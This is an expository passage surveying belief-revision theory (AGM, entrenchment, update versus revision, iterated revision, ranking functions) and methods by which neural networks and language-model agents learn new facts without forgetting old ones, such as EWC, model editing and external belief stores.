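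### Entrenchment and possible worlds

Logic doesn't determine which of the three beliefs the agent should give up. AGM therefore ranks beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent should be to give up each one. Suppose the agent read John's birthplace on a birth certificate and Pedro's on his CV, but only guessed that they were compatriots because both speak Portuguese. The guess is the least entrenched belief, so the agent drops it and concludes that the men are not compatriots.

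If $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ must be at least as entrenched as $p$, because an agent can't give up $q$ and keep $p$. Beyond such logical constraints, the agent or its designer has to supply the ordering. Gärdenfors suggested that laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more.

Adam Grove showed in 1988 that ordering possible worlds by plausibility gives the same revisions. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When it learns $p$, it comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where $p$ is true. One belief is more entrenched than another if the most plausible world where it is false is less plausible than the most plausible world where the other is false. In the example, the most plausible world with Massaguassú in Brazil is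 one where both birthplaces are right and the men aren't compatriots.

### Does AGM require minimal change?

Many researchers have described AGM as a theory of minimal change, in which an agent gives up as few beliefs as possible, choosing the least entrenched ones to discard. The usual justification for this is that information takes effort to acquire, so an agent shouldn't lose it needlessly.

Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that AGM doesn't follow this principle. Suppose one agent responds to the news about Massaguassú by forgetting everything else, while another keeps both birthplaces. The forgetful agent loses more old beliefs, but the other gains more new ones, such as "Massaguassú is in Brazil and John was born in Portugal", which neither agent believed before. So neither set of changes contains the other. Rott proves that this is true of any two different revisions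 by a sentence that contradicts the agent's beliefs.

The forgetful agent also satisfies all the AGM postulates, provided it forgets only when new information contradicts its beliefs. In terms of possible worlds, it treats every world its current beliefs rule out as equally implausible. An agent that follows the postulates must keep all its old beliefs when new information is consistent with them, but after a contradiction it need not keep any particular one.

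Rott also shows that an agent following AGM can drop a more entrenched belief and keep a less entrenched one. Suppose an agent believes that a library hasn't been upgraded and, less firmly, that a test passes. It is surest of all that the test would pass even after an upgrade. When it learns that the library has been upgraded, it rightly still believes that the test passes, and gives up "if the test passes, the library hasn't been upgraded". That conditional was more entrenched than the belief about the test, but only because it followed from the belief that the library hadn't been upgraded.

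Defenders of minimal change can reply that moving to the nearest possible worlds is a kind of minimal change. Rott answers that the ordering of worlds by nearness may be only a technical device, and that AGM lets an agent rank so many worlds as equally near that it still forgets everything. Another reply is that an agent should minimise only its loss of true beliefs. Rott proves that this would force the agent to take a side on every question, including those it knows nothing about.

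Rott argues only that AGM doesn't make agents conservative, not that they should be less conservative. A designer who shows that an agent satisfies the AGM postulates therefore still has to show that its ordering preserves the right beliefs.

### The dispute over recovery

AGM's recovery postulate for contraction looks more like a requirement to preserve beliefs:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

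Recovery requires that if an agent gives up $p$ and then adds it back, all its old beliefs return. This is reasonable for someone who briefly stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, but it can give the wrong result. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader should again believe in both the son and the daughter, though the only evidence for either was the novel.

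This happens because recovery makes the reader keep sentences such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The reader believed this conditional only because of the novel, but contraction doesn't remove it because it doesn't imply that she had a child.

David Makinson replied that such examples rely on information about why someone holds a belief, which a plain belief set doesn't contain. His reply defends the postulate for agents that lack this information, but an agent that knows where its beliefs came from should use that knowledge. It can keep a belief base, a list of the sentences it holds in their own right, and drop a derived sentence when it no longer follows from the list. Contraction on belief bases doesn't generally satisfy recovery.

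Removing recovery while keeping belief sets is harder. Under one proposal, severe withdrawal, even two unrelated beliefs are linked, so that giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then either giving up the belief about her car makes her lose the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse. The dispute matters little for revision, because the Levi identity yields the revision postulates even if contraction doesn't satisfy recovery.

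### Reasons and the source of new information

A more general objection is that an agent's reasons should determine what it keeps. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, distinguish evidence against a conclusion from evidence that undercuts the reason for it. If an object looks red and someone learns it is under a red light, they lose their reason for thinking it is red. The new information doesn't contradict the belief, because red things also look red under red light.

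The vacuity postulate then gives the wrong answer. Suppose a coding agent believes that its patch works because the tests passed, then learns that the tests ran on an old copy of the code. The patch could still work, so the news doesn't contradict the agent's belief, and by vacuity the agent should keep it.

A defender of AGM could reply that the agent also believed that the tests ran on the new code. The news contradicts that belief, so vacuity doesn't apply, and a suitable ordering could make the agent give up its belief about the patch too. This works only if the ordering already reflects which beliefs depend on which. Pollock and Gillies conclude that revision should start from the network of arguments behind the agent's beliefs, because two agents who hold the same beliefs for different reasons should respond differently to the same news. Truth maintenance systems record the reasons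 for each belief, which could support this kind of revision.

In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern object that AGM doesn't specify what it means to learn something. They imagine a medieval scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa, and they land together. One trial probably won't convince her that weight makes no difference, but AGM's success postulate requires an agent to accept any information it uses to revise its beliefs.

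Gärdenfors avoids this by applying revision only to sentences the agent has already decided to accept. This is consistent but leaves out the decision to accept them, which is often the difficult part. Other researchers have changed the theory so that new information does not automatically override old beliefs. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, an agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

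Friedman and Halpern think researchers should describe the situation before choosing postulates. If an agent's observations are always right, they never contradict each other, and the agent should never give them up. If observations can be wrong, the agent shouldn't automatically accept each one.

### Has the world changed?

AGM assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) proposed a separate operation, update, for when the world changes. As Aravanis (2021) recounts, Katsuno and Mendelzon's case against using AGM then relies on an example about a book and a magazine.

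Suppose an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If it learns that the book is there, it should conclude that the magazine isn't. If it learns instead that someone has just put the book there, it should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may already have been on the table.

Possible worlds show where the difference comes from. At the start there are two, one with only the book on the table and one with only the magazine. Revision keeps the world that fits the news and discards the other. Update keeps both and changes each to fit the news:

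| Possible world at the start | Revision: "the book is there" | Update: "someone put the book there" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book | Only the book | Only the book |
| Only the magazine | Ruled out | Both |

An agent therefore has to determine whether the world has changed before it can know which beliefs to keep. Suppose a coding agent knows that exactly one of two servers holds a database. If it reads "the database is on server A", it might conclude that server B doesn't hold the database and reuse B's disk. If the message meant that someone had just copied the database to A, the agent could delete the original. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching times to sentences, so that "exactly one server held the database on Monday" and "server A held it on Tuesday" don't imply anything about server B on Tuesday.

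When the agent can't tell which kind of news it has received, it can divide its credence. Suppose the book and the magazine were equally probable at first, and an undated message says that the book is on the table. If the agent then has 30% credence that someone put it there after the start, and whoever did so ignored what was already on the table, its credence that the magazine is there should be $0.3 \times 0.5$, or 15%. (The statistical methods for detecting change can supply the 30%.)

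Researchers agree less about the rules for update than about the distinction between update and revision. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten proposed update operations and found that most violated most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

### Revising more than once

An agent has to revise its beliefs repeatedly, but AGM puts few limits on how the agent's ordering should change after each revision. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) argues that AGM is too weak to ensure sensible responses to a sequence of observations.

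In their best-known example, someone sees a strange animal that appears to be a bird, then sees that it is red. An expert then says that it isn't a bird. The observer should still believe that it is red. But under Craig Boutilier's natural revision, which changes the ordering of worlds as little as possible, the observer loses that belief. The table shows the ordering before the expert speaks, starting from no opinion about the animal, with 0 for the most plausible worlds:

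| The animal | Natural revision | A rule that remembers the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of another colour | 1 | 1 |
| Red, not a bird | 2 | 1 |
| Another colour, not a bird | 2 | 2 |

An observer believes that an animal is a bird, then sees that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is not a bird. When the observer sees the colour, natural revision raises the plausibility of only the red-bird worlds, leaving red and non-red non-birds equally plausible. The observer therefore stops believing the animal is red once the expert rules out birds. The other rule also makes red worlds more plausible among the non-birds, so the belief survives. Changing the plausibility ordering as little as possible now can thus make the agent lose more beliefs later.

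Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates. In terms of possible worlds, a revision by $p$ must preserve the order among worlds where $p$ is true and the order among worlds where it is false. If a world where $p$ is true was more plausible than one where $p$ is false, it must remain more plausible, and if the two were equally plausible, it must not become the less plausible one. According to Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), the original 1994 postulates were not all consistent with AGM. Darwiche and Pearl solved this by making revision act on belief states, which can include an ordering, instead of on belief sets alone.

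The four postulates don't solve the red-bird problem, because natural revision satisfies all of them. Booth and Meyer's *Admissible and Restrained Revision* adds a condition that rules out natural revision by preventing an agent from completely ignoring its second-to-last observation.

The postulates may also be too strong. One of them requires that if $q$ contradicts $p$, learning $p$ and then $q$ leaves the agent with the same beliefs as learning $q$ alone. Suppose an agent learns in a single report that Alice and Bob both went to a party, then learns that Alice didn't go. The postulate makes the agent give up its belief that Bob went, unless it had other grounds for that belief. If it had received separate reports about Alice and Bob, it could keep the belief. An agent should therefore split a report into separate claims when one could be wrong without the other.

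In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019), Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates also conflict with Rohit Parikh's principle that news about one subject shouldn't change beliefs about an unrelated one. The principle would be useful to an agent with many beliefs, because the agent could revise its beliefs about one library without re-examining the rest.

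### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which he published in 1988, replace the bare ordering with numbers. Each world $w$ gets a rank $\kappa(w)$, a whole number that measures how surprising it would be if $w$ were the actual world. The least surprising worlds have rank 0, and a sentence has the rank of the least surprising world where it is true. An agent believes $p$ with firmness $\alpha$ if $\kappa(p) = 0$ and $\kappa(\neg p) = \alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 1. To come to believe $p$ with firmness $\alpha$, it changes the ranks to

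$$\kappa_{p,\alpha}(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w,\\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + \alpha & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } w.\end{cases}$$

Ranks work roughly like exponents on a very small probability. If each additional rank makes a world a thousand times less probable, subtracting $\kappa(p)$ corresponds to dividing by the probability of $p$, as in conditioning.

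Suppose the agent in the Massaguassú example would find it more surprising to be wrong about John's birthplace than about Pedro's, and least surprising to be wrong that the men are compatriots:

| What is true | Rank at first | After a reliable atlas (firmness 5) | After a doubtful website (firmness 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaguassú is in Portugal, and all three beliefs are true | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| It is in Brazil, and the men aren't compatriots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
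| It is in Brazil, and Pedro was born elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It is in Brazil, and John was born elsewhere | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Whichever source it used, the agent believes that Massaguassú is in Brazil and that the men aren't compatriots. If their passports then show that they are compatriots, the agent that used the atlas concludes that it was wrong about Pedro's birthplace. The agent that used the website can't tell whether it was wrong about Pedro or about Massaguassú, because the two explanations have the same rank.

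The agent still has to choose the firmness. Darwiche and Pearl's example revision rule gives a newly accepted sentence the lowest possible firmness, 1, and leaves the ranks unchanged if the agent already believes the sentence. Friedman and Halpern find some of these choices ad hoc. They also point out that confirming an existing belief should sometimes matter. If an agent believes $q$ more firmly than $p$ and learns that one of them is false, it should give up $p$, unless it had first received decisive confirmation of $p$, in which case it should give up $q$.

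### The smallest change in credences

The probabilistic counterpart of minimal change is to choose the new credences $Q$ that are closest to the old credences $P$ and fit what the agent has learned. The usual measure is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \ln \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

Suppose experience fixes new credences $q_i$ for a set of exclusive alternatives $E_i$ that cover every possibility. The relative entropy then splits into two parts:

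$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{P(E_i)} + \sum_i q_i\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid E_i) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid E_i)\big).$$

The agent can't alter the first sum, because experience has fixed the $q_i$. It can reduce the second to zero by leaving its credences conditional on each $E_i$ unchanged, which is Jeffrey's rule. If one $E_i$ becomes certain, the result is ordinary conditioning. The smallest change therefore agrees with conditioning in the standard cases, but only under this measure, since minimising the expected Brier score gave a different answer from Jeffrey's rule.

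Bas van Fraassen published a harder case in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half is divided equally between a headquarters area and a second company's area. She gives each quarter a credence of 25%. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

Minimising relative entropy raises her credence in Blue from 50% to about 53%, even though the message seems to give her no information about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. Odds of 9 to 1 would raise it to 59%, and certainty would raise it to 67%. Odds favouring the second company's area would have the same effect. Every possible message of this kind raises her credence in Blue, except that even odds leave it unchanged. So if she knows that such a message is coming and isn't certain that it will give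 even odds, her expected future credence in Blue is higher than her present one, which can't happen if she updates by conditioning.

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern argued in 1997 that she should condition on having received the message. Suppose headquarters would send it with probability 30% if she were in the Red headquarters area, 10% if she were elsewhere in Red territory, and 20% if she were in Blue. Conditioning gives odds of 3 to 1 for the headquarters area within Red and leaves her credence in Blue at 50%. With other probabilities, her credence in Blue could rise or fall. As with AGM, the right change depends on how the information reached her, which she can't determine from the message's content alone.

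### What can an agent compute?

Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general. No known method for problems this hard avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Sixty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion billion combinations. Many practical cases are much easier, but designers of large systems often have to use approximations. Almeida and Casals consider the effect of these approximations on AGM's guarantees poorly understood.

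They think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents. They also think systems from before AGM, such as Doyle's truth maintenance system, may offer useful ideas because their designers cared about speed and incremental changes. Their paper is a historical review and leaves the design of a working system to later research.

A language-model agent could keep a belief base in its external store and check only the entries connected to the new information. This would save a lot of work, but the agent could miss a contradiction between entries whose connection it hadn't detected.

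Almeida and Casals also note that AGM gives little guidance on where an entrenchment ordering should come from. An agent can't use its credences, because under AGM a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part, while the probability of a conjunction can be much lower than that of any part. If an agent has 99% credence in each of a hundred independent claims, its credence that all of them are true is about 37%. A designer could instead rank beliefs by the reliability of their sources and by how many other beliefs depend on them, but would have to test whether the agent then keeps the right ones.

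## How can a learning system change one thing and keep the rest?

An engineer can correct one entry in a belief base and leave the others alone, but a neural network doesn't store its beliefs as separate entries. Each weight helps produce the answers to many questions, so training the network on one new fact can also change its answers about other facts.

Suppose a small network estimates the log-odds that the old way of calling each function in a library works. It does this by adding a weight that all the functions share to a weight for that function alone. Every weight starts at 2, so the log-odds for every function are 4, a credence of 98%. Then one function gets a new interface, and training lowers its log-odds to −4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The shared weight and the function's own weight have equal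 effects, so each falls by 4. The log-odds for every other function drop from 4 to 0, leaving the network only 50% confident in calls that still work.

In general, if a small training step changes one output $f$ by $\Delta f$, it changes another output $g$ by about

$$\Delta g \approx \frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}\,\Delta f,$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how strongly $f$ responds to each weight. The fraction is zero if no weight affects both outputs. In the example it is one half, so a fall of 8 for one function causes a fall of 4 for the others.

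This overlap also lets a network generalise. If the call failed because someone had redesigned the whole library, the network would be right to lose confidence in the other calls. But one failed call doesn't show how far the change should spread.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. Companies freeze a model's weights when they deploy it, which protects its abilities but stops it from learning.

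A network that learns continually needs both stability (keeping abilities that are still useful) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones). It can lose plasticity, a problem Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. In an earlier version of the work, they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

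Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets the units that contribute least to the network's output. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) review this and later work. They accept that the method keeps a network able to learn late in its life, but point out that it does nothing to protect old abilities that recent data doesn't exercise.

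They also recommend testing a learner throughout each transition, because performance on old tasks can drop sharply when new training starts and then recover, and a test at the end would miss the drop. An agent can also do badly on an old task without having forgotten anything. Suppose a coding agent works on one project that uses version 2 of a library and another that uses version 3, so it needs both calling patterns. If it uses the wrong one, it may only have failed to work out which project it is in, and overwriting the old pattern would make things worse.

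### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, limits forgetting by making important weights harder to change. It approximates Bayesian conditioning. If a network learns from data set $A$ and then from data set $B$, and the two are independent given the weights $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(\theta \mid A, B) = \log P(B \mid \theta) + \log P(\theta \mid A) - \log P(B \mid A).$$

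The last term doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the network learned from $A$, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the weights $\theta^*_A$ that the network had after learning $A$. Training on $B$ then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

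The first term is the ordinary error on the new data. The second penalizes moving each weight away from its old value. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how much the network's predictions on the old data respond to small changes in weight $i$. Weights that barely affected those predictions can move freely. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old data matters relative to the new.

In the library example, suppose there are nine functions and the old data used them equally often. The shared weight affected nine times as many predictions as any function's own weight, so its Fisher information is nine times as large. If training again lowers one function's log-odds from 4 to −4, the cheapest way is to lower the shared weight by 0.8 and the function's own weight by 7.2. The log-odds for the other functions fall only to 3.2, and the network stays 96% confident in them instead of dropping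 to 50%. (An exact calculation would leave them at 98%. The old data fixed the sum of each pair of weights, so the other functions' own weights could rise to compensate, but EWC treats every weight separately.)

EWC works badly when an old belief has become false. For a single weight, the penalised solution is an average of the old and new values, weighted by the information behind each. If 950 old results support one value and 50 new results support another, the weight moves only 5% of the way to the new value. That is correct if the environment stayed the same for all 1,000 results, but if it changed after the first 950, those results describe an environment that no longer exists, and the weight should move all the way.

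Lowering $\lambda$ would help correct the false belief, but it would also weaken the protection of every true one. Meinert and colleagues similarly criticise this whole family of methods for accumulating protection without learning when to relax it. They add that the system that used EWC to learn a series of Atari games also relied on scheduled blocks of each game, a way to recognise which game it was playing, and separate stores of past experience.

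### Newer ways to limit forgetting

One approach is to give a network many small memories and train only a few at a time. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues did this with a language model that had a large pool of memory slots and used only a few for each input. To teach it new facts, they trained only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained on the same facts and 71% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

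This protects facts that don't share slots with the new facts. But the consequences of the old fact may be in other slots, and this doesn't ensure that the model corrects them too.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy given answers. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported in 2025 that it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even when both teach the new task equally well. A model forgot more the further its answers on the new task had moved from those it gave before.

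A small example shows why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning might differ. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, X and Y, and a model gives X 30% of the time, Y 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. An idealised reinforcement learner that only reweighted its own successful answers would end up giving X 75% of the time and Y 25%. Measured by relative entropy, this is a change of 0.92 nats, the smallest that removes all the wrong answers. If a teacher's examples all use Y, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving Y every time. That would also remove all the wrong answers, but with a change of 2.30 nats.

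But reinforcement learning can stay close to the old model only if the old model sometimes gives a correct answer. In the locked-chest experiments, models that almost never tried the hammer at the right time didn't learn to use it. Reinforcement learning also can't supply a fact the model has never encountered.

Another approach is to separate fast learning from slow learning, as brains seem to do. Transformer describes the hippocampus as storing new memories quickly in patterns with little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup built a reinforcement learner on a similar principle. It estimates each action's value as the sum of a permanent part, which changes slowly, and a temporary part, which quickly learns corrections for current conditions and then fades.

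In the library example, the permanent part could keep a function's log-odds at 4 while the temporary part supplied a correction of −8. If the agent went back to a project with the old interface, the correction would fade and the agent's confidence would return to 98%. But if the change was permanent, its fading would bring back a false belief unless the permanent part had learned the change by then. The agent therefore still has to judge whether a change will last.

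Google's Titans design applies a related idea to language models by adding a small memory network that changes its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Meinert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they review has yet shown both stability and plasticity over an open-ended lifetime.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

These methods protect old knowledge without identifying what has changed in the world. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2021 that if the world consists of separate causal mechanisms that don't influence one another, a change will usually affect only a few of them. A model divided in the same way could then correct the parts that represent those mechanisms and keep the rest.

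In symbols, such a model splits the probability of all the variables into one factor for each, given its direct causes:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i).$$

Suppose a package server is down 10% of the time. A build fails 90% of the time when the server is down and 20% of the time otherwise. Then the server becomes less reliable and is down half the time. An agent could store what it knows in either direction:

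| What the agent stores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *From cause to effect* | | |
| Server is down | 10% | 50% |
| Build fails if the server is down | 90% | 90% |
| Build fails if the server is up | 20% | 20% |
| *From effect to cause* | | |
| Build fails | 27% | 55% |
| Server is down if the build failed | 33% | 82% |
| Server is down if the build succeeded | 1% | 11% |

Both versions describe the same probabilities, but the first needs one correction and the second needs three. A single change can also make many predictions fail, so an agent that sees builds fail twice as often shouldn't conclude that it was wrong about how builds work.

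Most of the evidence for this argument comes from simple artificial problems. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed in 2019 that after the distribution of a cause changed, a model built from cause to effect could adapt from fewer examples than one built from effect to cause. Rémi Le Priol and colleagues later confirmed that this advantage was large when the cause changed, but they found that the effect-to-cause model sometimes adapted faster when the mechanism producing the effect changed instead.

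The argument also fails if a change affects many mechanisms at once, as when a company replaces its whole computer system. The agent also has to know which mechanisms are separate. If it hasn't noticed the package server, a change there will look like a change in how every build works. Training a language model to predict text doesn't guarantee that separate parts of its weights will represent separate causal mechanisms.

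### What should follow from an edited fact?

Model editing tries to change one fact inside a trained model. An editor typically picks a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and adjusts the weights until the model completes it with a different city. The edit should also change related answers and leave unrelated ones as they were.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody has defined which related answers should change when a model is edited. Suppose an editor teaches a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one. Negative facts cause the same problem, since teaching the model that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where the prime minister lives instead.

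The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven someone has seen was black. If only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two models with different background beliefs can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact. Hase and colleagues know of no editing study that takes this into account.

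An edit given only as a prompt and an answer also leaves out its source and context, so the model can't tell whether the world changed or its old belief was always wrong. If someone moved the Space Needle to London, the model should still believe that it once stood in Seattle, but if it was always in London, that belief is wrong too.

The problem is worst for edits that provide a conclusion with no evidence. If the coding agent's release notes list a single renamed function argument in version 3, most of the consequences are clear.

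Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to get a precise standard for what credence each edit should produce in related facts. The language model usually learned the edited fact but didn't change its other probabilities to match.

Edits can also spread too far. Studies from 2024 found both problems in pretrained models. They also found that the spread of an edit between two inputs is related to how similar the inputs' gradients are, which is consistent with the formula for the library example.

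### When an exception splits a category

A model may need to change its response to some members of a category it has learned to treat alike. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, give the example of Snow White, who learns not to let the witch in and later learns to let in a friend wearing the witch's clothes. She has to change her response to the friend without changing her response to the witch.

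They suggest that language models handle similar cases by reusing an internal component, which they call a lifted state. Its filter determines how strongly each input activates it, and its value is what it adds to the model's internal representation. If the witch and the disguised friend activate the same state, changing its value affects the response to both. To change only its response to the friend, the model has to represent the friend differently, narrow the filter, or use another component.

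To test this, the researchers trained seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to give whole numbers the arbitrary labels "positive" and "negative". Multiples of 2 and 5 were positive, and multiples of 3 were negative. The first stage of training left out multiples of 4, and the models mostly labelled them positive, like other even numbers. In the second stage, the researchers taught the models that multiples of 4 were negative, while repeating examples of the other groups with their old labels.

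Most models learned the exception, but their accuracy on the other even numbers fell and only partly recovered. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5, which had the same label but didn't belong to the category with the exception. The same pattern appeared whether the researchers trained all the weights, used LoRA, or froze the weights and only put examples in the model's context.

The results fit the lifted-state explanation but don't establish it. To label 14 and 16 correctly, a model has to work out which is a multiple of 4, and these models had to answer without a long calculation. Some may have had trouble telling the two groups apart rather than separating a shared state. The groups also excluded numbers that fit more than one group, so all the multiples of 5 were odd. A model that started labelling even numbers negative would do badly on the multiples of 2 but still get the multiples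 of 5 right.

Learning a broad rule before its exception may even help. With all the weights trained, all seven models reached higher average accuracy by learning in two stages than by learning the exception from the start. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached 84% instead of 81%. The temporary loss of accuracy on other even numbers may be part of reorganising what the model learned first.

### Rules that earn and lose their authority

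An external belief store avoids these problems by keeping each belief separate. *EvoBelief* describes an agent with frozen weights that records rules of the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ will happen". Each rule keeps a list of the evidence for and against it, and goes through a life cycle:

1. The agent proposes a rule when a prediction fails or when it needs to know something to choose its next action. It can keep several rival rules.
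2. It tests the rule with later observations or an experiment. It decides before each test which results would support the rule and which would refute it.
3. In most of the environments, the rule can guide plans once it has worked in at least two episodes and with at least two different objects. The event that suggested the rule isn't enough.
4. If a counterexample appears, the agent narrows the rule to the cases its remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops guiding plans but can return later.
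5. The agent retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world with two rooms, a locked door and three keys. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to open the door and lift a box in the far room. For the first 20 episodes only the blue key worked, although the door was red. Then, without warning, only the green key worked. Two versions of the game had another hidden rule that never changed.

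| Further hidden rule | With learned rules, before the switch | After | Without learned rules, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 78% | 48% | 50% |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 62% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent must push the door again with empty hands after unlocking it | 78% | 82% | 2% | 0% |

In one run, the agent found in episode 6 that the blue key opened the locked door, and it used this rule until episode 20. The rule then failed at the first step of episodes 21 and 22. After the second failure, the agent stopped counting the evidence it had gathered for that rule before the switch, but kept its evidence for the other rules. EWC would have kept pulling towards the old belief. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting, and in episode 26 it confirmed a rule for the green key.

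Success in the second version rose after the switch, probably because the agent kept what it had learned about lifting the box. In the third version, it stored unlocking and opening the door as two rules and had to relearn only the rule for unlocking. The argument about independent mechanisms predicts this, although the researchers designed the game so that only one mechanism would change.

The researchers had also used these runs of the second and third versions to develop the system. On new runs of both versions, success was lower but still rose from 63% before the switch to 76% after. Without learned rules, success was 2.5% before the switch and 0% after. Without experiments, the agent solved almost nothing.

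Letting the agent use a rule after a single success made little difference (68% success instead of 70%), which the researchers report as a null result. In this game an action always has the same effect, so one success is strong evidence. If a key jammed one time in five, a few counterexamples wouldn't show that a rule had become false. The researchers agree that random effects would require statistical tests instead of simple counts.

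Learned rules also helped when nothing changed. Across 134 simulated household tasks, they raised success from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. Without learned rules, the agent tried to cool the mug from across the room, which had no effect, and it never recovered. With the rules, it walked to the fridge first. The advantage was smaller when agents could also look up what had happened in earlier episodes. GPT-5.4 with learned rules then solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 72% for a rival system that stored past experiences, a difference that could be due to chance.

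### Writing beliefs down for a model to read

A store can also hold beliefs as ordinary text. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly improved the scaffold of another agent whose model stayed frozen. The coding agent kept a document that recorded each belief's scope, confidence and status, along with the evidence for and against it. Before testing a change, it wrote down which tasks the change should help and which belief the change would test. It then compared the results with its prediction and corrected that belief.

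In one case, the agent predicted that summarising the evidence before answering would help on tasks with a long history. The change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary sometimes replaced an answer that was already right. The agent then used the summary only when the first answer was missing or a placeholder, and five more tasks passed without any breaking. In another case, the score changed but, according to the records, the new code had never run, so the agent didn't count the result as evidence for its belief.

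The comparison below is with a coding agent that could read all the earlier changes and results but kept no such document.

| Test | Tasks | Success without the document | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (long conversations) | 400 | 53% | 61% |
| LoCoMo (long conversations) | 1,449 | 38% | 45% |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | 99 | 34% | 49% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 372 | 77% | 80% |
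| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 66 | 47% | 49% |

The document helped on all five, but each figure comes from a single run of the improvement process, and the last gap amounts to one or two tasks. In a separate test with three shorter runs per method, average success on the training tasks was 47% with the full method and 43% with either free-form notes or no notes. The results of individual runs overlapped, so this is only weak evidence that structured beliefs work better than notes.

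Chen and colleagues also tested whether the document's content mattered. They gave the document to a fresh model and asked which kinds of question a change would help. The model identified 54% of the improvements with the real document, 46% with a falsified copy in the same format, and 44% with no document. The three conditions ranked in the same order in all four runs they examined, but four runs are too few to rule out chance.

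The method assumes that the environment stays fixed during a run. The researchers note that if it changed, the agent would have to detect the change and discount older evidence, which the method doesn't do. The confidence figures are the coding agent's own estimates, and nobody has checked their calibration.

### Must the model read its own rules?

An external store is easy to inspect and correct, but a written correction helps only if it affects what the agent does. Transformer compares current models to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes.

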